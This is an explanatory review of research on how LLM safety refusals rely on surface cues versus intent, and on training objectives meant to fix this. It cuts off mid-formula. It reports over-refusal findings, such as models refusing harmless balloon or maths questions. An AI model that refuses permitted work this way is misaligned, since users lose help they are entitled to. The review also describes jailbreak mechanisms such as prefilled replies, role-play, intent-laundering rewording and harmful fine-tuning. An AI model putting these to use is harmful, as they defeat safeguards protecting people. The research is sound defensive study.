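# Auxiliary training objectives that change which input features a language model's safety decisions rely on

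## What is a safety decision based on, and how can a loss term change that?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, and to answer the rest. A safety decision is the model's choice to refuse or comply, or the label of harmful or harmless that a separate classifier gives to text it screens. Ideally, the decision depends on intent, meaning what the request asks for, regardless of its wording or format. In practice, it may depend on surface cues, such as alarming words, that correlate with harmfulness in the training data but do not make a request harmful.

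An auxiliary objective is a term added to the main training loss, or a constraint on training, meant to change how the model solves its task. Researchers have proposed many such objectives to make safety decisions depend less on cues and more on intent. It is hard to tell whether they protect against kinds of attack absent from training or only move the weak point somewhere else.

The running example is a pair of questions from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), one about how to blow up a house and the other about how to blow up a balloon. Both contain the alarming phrase "blow up", but their intent is completely different. After Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on ordinary safety data, it refused both.

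### From a message to a refusal

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It writes a reply by choosing one token, appending it and repeating. Before the model reads a user's message, software wraps the message in a chat template, which is fixed text and markers that separate system instructions, user turns and assistant turns. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, which signals to the model that a reply should start (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

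Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture, has several attention heads in parallel. For the current token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. So when the model writes the first word of its reply, it can draw on "blow up", on "house" or "balloon", and on the template markers. Telling the two questions apart requires combining the verb with its object, which is much harder than spotting the alarming phrase.

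A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by showing it prompts x with model replies y and minimising

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier reply tokens)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply. Developers usually mask the prompt, as Lambert notes, meaning that they leave its tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write replies and not to predict questions. The prompt still shapes the reply through attention. But nothing in this loss specifies which part of the prompt the reply should depend on, and that gap is where most of the trouble starts.

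Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋). For the house question, a refusal would be preferred to instructions. The most common version comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), with the loss

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β·log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) is the logistic function, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that copy. The loss falls as the model's probability for the preferred reply, divided by the frozen copy's, rises relative to the same ratio for the rejected reply.

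In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a scoring system assigns each a reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the model's divergence from π₀. A popular variant, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each prompt and makes each one more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Leading laboratories use many more stages, but these three are enough to follow the experiments on safety shortcuts, which mostly use open models of modest size.

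### Why several features fit the same labels

Safety training data typically pair harmful requests with stock refusals that open with an apology and a statement of inability. Suppose every request in such a set that contains "blow up" is harmful. The rule "refuse if the phrase appears" and the rule "refuse if the user wants to destroy something" then reach the same loss, so nothing in the loss favors the second. A learned rule that relies on a surface cue instead of intent is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem.

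Even harmless phrases can become cues for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, where training also ties "create a video" and "can you help me" to refusal because they appear in the same prompt. Data for guard models, the classifiers that label prompts or replies as harmful or harmless, provides an extreme case. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that no harmful reply in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains a refusal, so refusal wording in that dataset always predicts the harmless label.

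Training on stock refusals makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Kim and Kim have fairly direct evidence for this, because they kept the requests fixed and changed only the target replies. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in XSTest when trained on a stock refusal followed by a reason, and 71% when trained on the reason alone. With the stock refusal removed, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A plausible explanation is that the model has to process a request to say what is wrong with it, whereas a stock refusal fits any request.

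In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 150 harmful prompts and had another model write a harmless counterpart to each, keeping the words to which refusals were most sensitive. A 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained for safety with GRPO refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones, so it barely separated the two sets. The 94.67% figure does not estimate how often such a model refuses ordinary users, because the instructions for writing the harmless prompts asked for text that would trip a naive keyword filter.

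### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

When two rules fit the training data equally well, training often settles on the worse one. This is partly due to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first and sometimes to stop there. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested networks on images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit. Their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were scrambled across classes, but changed very little when the photographs were scrambled. On synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

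These data sets are artificial. As *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains, nobody has a general definition of a "feature", so researchers build data where the features are obvious. It is a reasonable guess that "blow up" is a simpler feature than intent for a pretrained language model, but the image experiments did not measure this.

The other part of the answer is gradient starvation, in which one feature reduces the loss so far that too little error remains for the model to learn another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect precisely for a simplified network, where one feature starves a second if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second.

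Logistic loss illustrates this effect. Treat the safety decision as a single score s, positive for refusal and negative for compliance, and let y be +1 if the model should refuse and −1 if it should comply. The margin m = y·s measures how far the score lies on the correct side. The loss is log(1+e^(−m)), and the size of its slope, 1/(1+e^m), scales every update to every feature's weight. This factor is 0.5 at margin 0. Once the alarming phrase alone has brought the margin on the house question to 5, the factor is about 0.0067, some 75 times smaller. Updates to the weight on intent shrink by the same factor, so the model nearly stops learning about intent, even if it has learned nothing about it so far.

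The model learns to rely on the phrase before intent because the phrase is the stronger signal. Suppose it feeds into the score three times as strongly as intent does. Starting from zero, its contribution then grows nine times as fast, because signal strength scales both the update to the weight and the weight's effect on the score. When the margin reaches 5, the phrase supplies 4.5 of it and intent 0.5. This imbalance causes both over-refusal and vulnerability. The balloon question gets +4.5 for the phrase and −0.5 for its harmless intent, for a score of 4, which is a 98% chance of refusal. A harmful request in mild words scores −4, which is a 98% chance of compliance.

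Longer training does not fix this toy model, because the two contributions keep growing in a nine-to-one ratio. *Gradient Starvation* reports a similar result for a real two-layer network on a small classification task, where longer training, weight decay and dropout each failed to recover the neglected coordinate. Adding a counterexample has a much larger effect. If the balloon question enters training with a helpful answer, its margin is −4 and its factor is 0.98, nearly 150 times the factor for the house question. The update then lowers the weight on the phrase and raises the weight on intent.

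All three kinds of training contain some version of this factor. In supervised fine-tuning, the update to a reply token's score scales with one minus the token's current probability. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the weight on each pair is the logistic factor itself, which is 0.5 when the two replies are tied and 0.0067 when the preferred reply leads by 5. In GRPO, if every sampled reply to a prompt is a refusal and gets the same reward, no reward differs from the average, so the rewards provide no training signal. Liu and colleagues observed roughly this after about 100 steps, when rewards were close to their maximum and the policy loss dropped sharply.

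Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why safety training suffers more than mathematics training. Answers to mathematics problems vary, so no constant response can fit them, and the remaining error keeps training the model to use the harder features. Refusals are nearly identical, so a constant response fits them well. The analysis is heuristic, as they acknowledge, because it treats the shortcut as almost constant across prompts. That assumption describes a training set of harmful requests better than one that also includes harmless requests with real answers.

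### Adding a term

Auxiliary objectives generally take the form

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. The term is useful because it can supply a gradient after the main loss has run dry. With the main factor at 0.0067, an auxiliary term whose own factor is still 0.5 contributes 0.05 at λ = 0.1, more than seven times as much. The same arithmetic explains the danger. A large λ lets the auxiliary term dominate, and the model gives up other abilities to satisfy it.

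*Gradient Starvation* proposed an early example, a penalty on the square of the network's output score. In the toy case with λ = 0.1, the penalty stops the margin at about 1.6, where the factor is still 0.16. But a penalty that depends only on the score cannot favour intent over the phrase if the two always occur together in the data, so the nine-to-one split remains. An objective aimed at intent needs extra information to tell the two features apart, for instance from examples that hide the phrase or vary it while intent stays fixed.

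Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off that λ controls. Their auxiliary loss rewards the model for producing the same refusal when it cannot attend to the chat template. The template gap below is the average drop, in percentage points, from the share of harmful prompts the model resists with the template to the share it resists without it. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| λ | Template gap | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
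|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.47 | 90.8 |
| 0.05 | 3.11 | 91.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.63 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 88.6 |

The difference between the two ends of the table is informative. The largest weight closes most of the gap, but the model trained with it solves 19 fewer of the 500 problems than the one trained with the best setting. The differences between the middle settings are probably noise, since the gap varied by a point or two between runs when Liu and colleagues repeated a related experiment on a smaller model with different random seeds.

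Objectives differ in where they act. Some act on the reply, by changing how much each token counts in the loss or by starting the reply partway through. They are meant to counter shallow alignment, in which safety training changes behaviour mainly over the first few tokens. Others act on the prompt, by hiding the template or particular words during training. A third kind gives the model several wordings of the house question and penalises differences in its response. Objectives on attention constrain which tokens the heads draw on, so that the decision depends on "house" as well as "blow up". Others train or penalise selected heads or activations. These categories can overlap, as when Liu and colleagues hide the template by blocking attention to it, which acts on both the prompt and attention.

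### Attacks and the two scores

An attack family is a class of attempts to obtain harmful output that share a mechanism. There is no standard list. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) distinguishes seven families of prompt-based attack, persuasion among them. *TERM* (2026) tests a different seven, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses five. The ones that matter most for auxiliary objectives are these:

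- Role-play framing tells the model to act as a character, or inside a fiction, to which its usual rules do not apply.
- An optimised suffix is a string that a search procedure, often guided by the model's own gradients, tunes and appends to a request until the model complies.
- In model-written rewording, a second language model revises the request again and again in response to the target's replies.
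- Encoding attacks disguise the request in a cipher or an unusual format.
- Multilingual attacks put the request in a language where safety training is weaker.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages.
- With a prefilled reply, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.
- Template removal sends the request without the usual chat template.

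The taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. The relevant case here is the adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

Researchers summarise the results with two scores. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful reply. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Both depend on how researchers identify a refusal. Xue and colleagues search replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This takes little compute, but the phrases are themselves a surface cue. The search would count many refusals from Kim and Kim's reason-only models as successful attacks, because those models decline without the stock phrase. Kim and Kim instead used a language model to judge the replies.

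Attack success and over-refusal rates need to be read together, because a model can score zero on the first by refusing everything or zero on the second by answering everything. Training can come close to producing a model that refuses everything. Xue and colleagues took a Llama 3 model whose refusals an outside developer had removed, and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 general instructions paired with normal answers. Its attack success rate on three benchmarks fell from at least 80% to between 0% and 1.4%, but it also refused 95.75% of the questions in GSM-8k, a set of school math problems, none of which it had refused before.

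## How can we test which feature a decision depends on?

Attack success and over-refusal rates together reveal a model that refuses everything, but they don't show which feature a model relied on. A model that refuses whenever "blow up" appears gives the same answer to the house question as a model that refuses because the request is harmful. If every harmful prompt in a benchmark contains alarming words and no harmless prompt does, both models score perfectly.

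In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, overuse alarming phrases that real attackers would avoid. They reworded the requests to remove the alarming language but keep the intent. Across ten models, the mean attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% before the rewording and 87.54% after it. On HarmBench, the rate was 10.55% before and 79.10% after. The rewording changed other things too, so vocabulary may not account for the whole increase. But a low attack success rate on the original requests clearly gives little assurance that a model will refuse requests with the same intent when they are worded differently.

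### Varying cue and intent separately

To separate the effect of the cue from the effect of intent, researchers need four groups of prompts: harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the cue. In the running example, these could be the house question, the same question in milder words, the question about blowing up a balloon, and a question about inflating one. The table gives invented refusal rates for a model before and after training with a successful auxiliary objective.

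| Request | Refusal before (%) | Refusal after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with cue | 98 | 95 |
| Harmful, without cue | 62 | 90 |
| Harmless, with cue | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless, without cue | 2 | 2 |

The cue effect is the change in the refusal rate when only the cue changes, averaged over harmful and harmless requests. The intent effect is the change when only the intent changes, averaged over requests with and without the cue. Before training:

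cue effect = ½[(98 − 62) + (40 − 2)] = 37 points

intent effect = ½[(98 − 40) + (62 − 2)] = 59 points

After training, the cue effect is 6.5 points and the intent effect is 86.5.

A conventional evaluation would not show this improvement, because all of the gain is in the groups where cue and intent disagree. It uses only harmful prompts with alarming words, where refusal falls from 98% to 95%, and everyday harmless prompts, where refusal stays at 2%, so the objective would appear to have done slight damage. For comparison, the toy model of gradient starvation, where the phrase supplies 4.5 of the score and intent 0.5, has a cue effect of 97.5 points and an intent effect of 1.1 points.

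*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) includes this test, with the analysis fixed in advance. A Qwen model refused 100% of harmful prompts, with or without trigger words. It refused 59% of harmless prompts with trigger words and 8% of those without. On average, the refusal rate was 66.5 points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones (the intent effect) and 25.5 points higher with trigger words than without (the cue effect).

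Trigger words also affected refusal, so the paper's conclusion that refusal tracks harm and not surface wording is too strong. That conclusion is based on the harmful prompts, where refusal was already at its maximum and trigger words could not raise it. On harmless prompts, trigger words raised the refusal rate by 51 points. In a rerun with refusal rates further from the maximum, the model refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of harmful prompts without them and 12% of harmless prompts with them. In a logistic regression on the rerun, harm had a much larger effect than trigger words, multiplying the odds of refusal by about 17 compared with about 1.7.

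### Minimal pairs

Most tests cover only part of the two-by-two design. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 harmful counterparts made by editing these questions as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Because the alarming word stays in place, a difference in refusal has to come from the rest of the question.

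The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 99.5% of the harmful questions and 38% of the harmless ones. Without its original system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, it fully refused 97.5% of the harmful questions and 14% of the harmless ones, which widened the gap from 61.5 to 83.5 points. With the system prompt, for example, the model called the balloon question "not meaningful" and did not answer it, but without the prompt it answered readily. The weights were identical in both cases, so if an experiment introduces a new training objective and also changes the system prompt, researchers cannot attribute the gain to the objective.

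Röttger and colleagues attribute the mistaken refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to particular words. This is plausible for Llama 2, but XSTest alone cannot establish it, because it has no harmless questions without alarming words. Xue and colleagues' model, which refused nearly all school maths problems, would probably appear extremely sensitive to words on XSTest. The test also lacks harmful questions in mild language, so it cannot reveal whether a model answers harmful questions because they lack alarming words. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that XSTest can expose a weakness but that passing it does not demonstrate a general strength. AIMS's *XSTest*, an entry in a Stanford database of benchmarks, lists the test as saturated, meaning that passing has become common.

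An inaccurate method of counting refusals can make a cue appear to affect a model's decisions when it does not. For example, GPT-4 began its answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and a search for stock phrases counted this as a refusal. Across all the harmless questions, the search gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2%, while human annotators found 8.4%, including partial refusals.

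### Changing the cue

Rewording harmful requests produces the group of prompts that XSTest lacks. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured how much single words affect refusal in small open models. Replacing the most influential word in a harmful prompt lowered refusal, but a guard model's harmfulness scores for the replies rose by at most 0.04. Counting only refusals would therefore have overstated the danger.

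Larger changes in wording matter much more. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of bluntness. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 12 (1.9%) of the blunt versions and 340 (52.6%) of the indirect ones. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent had stayed the same, and most of the answers were harmful when judged as answers to the original request.

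This difference of about 51 points is hard to reconcile with *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, where removing trigger words from harmful prompts changed refusal by 0 points in one run and 7 in the other. However, the experiments used different models, and the one with the larger difference changed how plainly the request stated the harm instead of removing trigger words. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that in a small model, the grammatical form of harmful requests also changed attack success by up to 24 points, and by up to 60 when each request got ten attempts.

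A low cue effect therefore provides little evidence about cues the researchers did not vary. An objective could remove a model's sensitivity to alarming words but leave it just as sensitive to tone, a weakness the test would miss if it varied only the words.

### Keyword attribution

Attribution methods start from a refusal and estimate how much each word contributed to it. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built a benchmark called XSB for this purpose. It has 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts, each with labels on the words that may cause a refusal. They compared three methods on Llama-3.1-8B:

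- Feature ablation masks a word and measures the change in the output. It matched the labelled words with an accuracy of 0.71.
- Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients as the input moves from a neutral baseline to the real prompt. Its accuracy was 0.76.
- SHAP averages a word's contribution over different combinations of the other words. It did best, at 0.82.

Accuracy here means agreement with labels, which mark words that might cause a refusal, not necessarily the words that did. A more basic problem is that "blow up" should get a high score in the house question even if the model judges intent perfectly, because the question is no longer harmful without the phrase. Attribution is more informative for the balloon question, where a refusal that depends heavily on "blow up" does suggest a shortcut. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) offers similar evidence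 from inside a model. It traced the flow of information between tokens on XSTest questions and found a shortcut towards harmful words.

Yuan and colleagues then weakened the influence of the words that SHAP had flagged. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, this raised compliance with harmless prompts from 86.8% to 96.4%, but it raised compliance with harmful prompts even more, from 28.5% to 44.0%. The side effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where compliance with harmful prompts rose from 68.5% to 71.5%. The flagged words probably carried real information about intent as well as acting as cues. Training methods that use token sensitivity scores to choose which words to hide could therefore remove information the model needs to recognize harmful prompts.

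XSB also shows that a model can get a higher safety score by refusing more harmful prompts, yet be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen2-VL refused 90.85% of the harmful prompts, compared with 81.3% for DeepSeek-R1, but it also refused 27.4% of the harmless prompts, fully or partly, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can't be certain which cues ordinary training data offers a model, but they can add a known one. In a simple design, they train a classifier on two features that always occur together, for example with Spanish computer code in one class and English prose in the other. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code then shows whether it learned the language or the type of text. By repeating this with many pairs, researchers can give each feature a strength, similar to a chess rating, so that the gap between two strengths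 predicts which feature the classifier will follow. For safety training, the important comparison is between alarming wording and intent.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted false patterns in data for three tasks: maths problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints on the wording. In one data set, correct answers contained a date that had nothing to do with the question. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the data. The team trained three Llama models on nine data sets with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and KTO, a preference method that uses single replies labelled good or bad instead of comparing pairs. This produced 162 models.

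Supervised fine-tuning often reached 40% to 48% accuracy on several of the document tasks, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods, but the preference methods did better on maths. Raising the share of affected data from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy, but sometimes made little difference or increased it.

The experiment gives no reason to expect that switching from one standard training method to another will remove shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because none of the tasks involved refusal and many of the planted patterns were in the replies, whereas an alarming word that might trigger a refusal is in the prompt. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance on a cue, since some of the data sets restricted the answers to a narrow range, which can lower accuracy for other reasons.

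Kim and Kim planted a cue word in safety training data. They started with 256 harmful requests whose replies gave only a reason for declining. They then made five versions of this data, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, they added a stock refusal to the replies for the roughly 51 requests that contained the word. They tested the resulting models on 250 harmless but alarming-looking questions, 50 for each word. Each model complied less with questions that contained its cue word, while its compliance with the others stayed largely unchanged.

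The requests were the same in all five versions, so the placement of the stock refusals must explain the difference. This is fairly direct evidence that safety training can tie refusal to a single word. It does not show how strongly refusal depends on that word compared with the request's intent, since every training request was harmful.

### The refusal direction

Behavioural tests show what changes a decision but not where in the model the change happens. To look inside the model, researchers can switch off attention heads or study activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space.

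In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for three health benefits of yoga. A later study by Wollschläger and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that infinite families of directions, not just one, can mediate refusal.

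Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their comparison could not separate harm from refusal, because chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones. Cue and intent are confounded in much the same way in safety data.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the confound by adding harmful instructions the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, so accepted harmful instructions were close to refused harmful ones. At the last token of the chat template, activations clustered by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful instructions were close to accepted harmless ones. They report a cosine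 similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, which means the two are nearly perpendicular.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

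The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because pushing the model towards negative words would also produce "No", whatever its judgement. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to this question, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may trigger refusal words directly. The same test on harmful requests supports this reading. Adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which would be strange if the direction made the model judge a request as more harmful.

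The harmfulness signal can also change with wording when the intent stays the same. *Mood Matters* found that it stayed stable across grammatical forms, but in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* it fell as the wording became softer. The prompts that researchers use to find the direction may contribute to this. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed its direction from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary harmless ones. AdvBench is full of alarming phrases, so a direction computed this way could partly represent vocabulary.

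### Changing refusals without changing the judgement of harm

An auxiliary objective that rewards refusals may strengthen the link between a model's internal harm signal and its reply without improving the signal. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions weakened this link but had minimal impact on the signal.

Sometimes the link between a model's judgement of harm and its refusals needs fixing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested harmless and harmful prompts, each with and without trigger words. Harmless prompts with trigger words averaged only 0.225 on an internal measure of harm that runs from 0 to 1, but the model refused 59% of them. Harmful prompts scored 0.98 with or without trigger words. Much of this model's over-refusal seems to arise after the judgement of harm, so an objective that changes only refusals could help considerably.

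A stronger link from harm to refusal would help less with other failures. Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals under successful attacks from three families. Role-play framing suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, model-written rewording suppressed the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. A stronger link should therefore help against role-play, but it would do little when the model does not register the prompt as harmful. The signals recovered once the model began its reply, strongly for role-play and rewording and weakly for code, but by then the model had usually committed to answering.

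HARC, their auxiliary objective, therefore acts on both signals. For a harmful prompt it adds the loss

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the equivalent for refusal at the template token, and m is the target value. The loss is zero only when both signals reach m. For harmless prompts, the loss instead penalises any positive value of either signal. A matching term covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, and two further terms train explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original's.

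Across four attacks, average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. After training, Llama's activations for the role-play and rewording attacks also moved into the region of plainly harmful requests, so the objective changed Llama's internal representations as well as its refusals. Testing whether it also made the harm signal less dependent on wording would require measuring both that signal and refusals in all four groups of the two-by-two test.

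## Why does safety training mostly affect the start of a reply, and can it reach further?

A language model reads its own earlier words as input, along with the user's message and the chat template, so the opening of a reply is an input feature like any other and can become a cue for whether to refuse. Whether a reply to the house question starts with "I cannot" or with an offer to help, nearly every natural continuation is consistent with that opening.

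Safety training can therefore make a model refuse just by raising the probability of a few opening words, without changing anything after them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that developers' safety training does roughly this, and called the result shallow safety alignment. They tested Llama 2 and early Gemma models, which are now old, but most later work on the problem starts from their account.

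### How the opening carries the rest

Qi and colleagues wrote the first words of each reply for base models, which had gone through no safety training. Without a prewritten opening, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Four other refusal openings lowered it to between 5.4% and 16.4%. The same apology lowered base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Continuing a refusal is a common pattern in ordinary text, so these models could do it without any training on which requests to refuse.

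To find where safety training had changed the chat versions, the team gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful answer and compared their predictions at each position k. The measure was the KL divergence

Dₖ = Σᵥ π_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) · log[ π_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / π_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

where x is the request, y is the harmful answer and v runs over every possible next token. Dₖ is zero when the two models agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Several words into a harmful answer, in other words, the chat model behaved much like a model without safety training.

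Safety training that mostly affects the start of a reply can look effective in testing. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model gives the answer with probability 0.0009 when asked directly. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the model completes the answer with probability 0.9.

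Prefilling a reply bypasses the refusal opening directly. Attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1% with five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled and 57.0% with 40 tokens. Optimised suffixes bypass the refusal indirectly, because they are usually chosen to make an affirmative opening likely. Sampling many replies at unusual settings can also produce one that happens not to open with a refusal.

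Fine-tuning can permanently remove the refusal at the start of a reply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the answers had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's predictions changed most at those tokens.

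They attribute the shallowness to a lack of training data in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns to refusal. People who write example replies have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model's own replies reliably open with a refusal, the model is almost never trained on the middle of a harmful answer.

### Teaching a model to turn back

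The obvious remedy is to supply the missing cases. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the loss

loss = α · E[ −log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

Half of the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, and the model has to refuse after reading that many tokens of the harmful answer. The loss does not cover the harmful tokens, so the model isn't trained to write them. The second term, with α = 0.2, trains the model to reproduce its original answers y′ to ordinary instructions x′, which is meant to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

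After this training, attack success with 40 prefilled tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training examples included prefills of up to 100 tokens, so this attack is close to what the model was trained on. Optimised suffixes are a better test of transfer because the examples contained none. Their success fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, but only from 36.5% to 18.4% on the other set of harmful requests. The model's win rate on a test of general instructions dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

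*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) arrived at a similar diagnosis at about the same time. Across 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words within the first five tokens of 478 replies and after that point in only two. The proposed method, decoupled refusal training, adds a second term to the recovery loss:

loss = −log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains the model to stop at 200 positions, while a recovery example trains it to stop at only one. The safety data paired 3,000 plain harmful requests with safe and harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Llama-3-70B.

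| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Recovery examples | "Sorry" at every position | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Model-written rewording (PAIR) | 76.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| Role-play framing | 41.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Cipher | 51.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Template removal | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Automated prompt search (AutoDAN) | 74.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

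Recovery examples helped a lot against attacks that get the model to continue a text, such as template removal, but did not help against attacks that use code or rewording. The term that trains every position helped against all six attacks, even though the safety data was built from plain requests rather than from these attacks. This is some of the better evidence that an objective on the reply can protect against unfamiliar attacks.

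The code result also shows why depth might matter for judging intent. In that attack, the harmful request emerges only as the model fills in the code, so the model may not have enough information to refuse at the first token. Chua and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, because the internal harm signal recovered after the reply began, though only weakly for code.

However, decoupled refusal training also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%, so some of the improvement in the table may come from the model refusing anything suspicious. Adding 200 XSTest samples to the training data brought over-refusal down to 18.0%, while average attack success rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. But the remaining XSTest questions are of the same ten types as those in the training data, so 18.0% probably understates over-refusal on other harmless requests.

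### Holding the opening in place

Recovery examples gave less protection when someone fine-tuned the model on harmful data. For that case Qi and colleagues designed a loss that leaves alignment shallow and protects the shallow part:

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log[ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the aligned model, and y is whatever reply the fine-tuning data contains. The formula looks complicated, but its effect is to multiply each token's ordinary gradient by a weight

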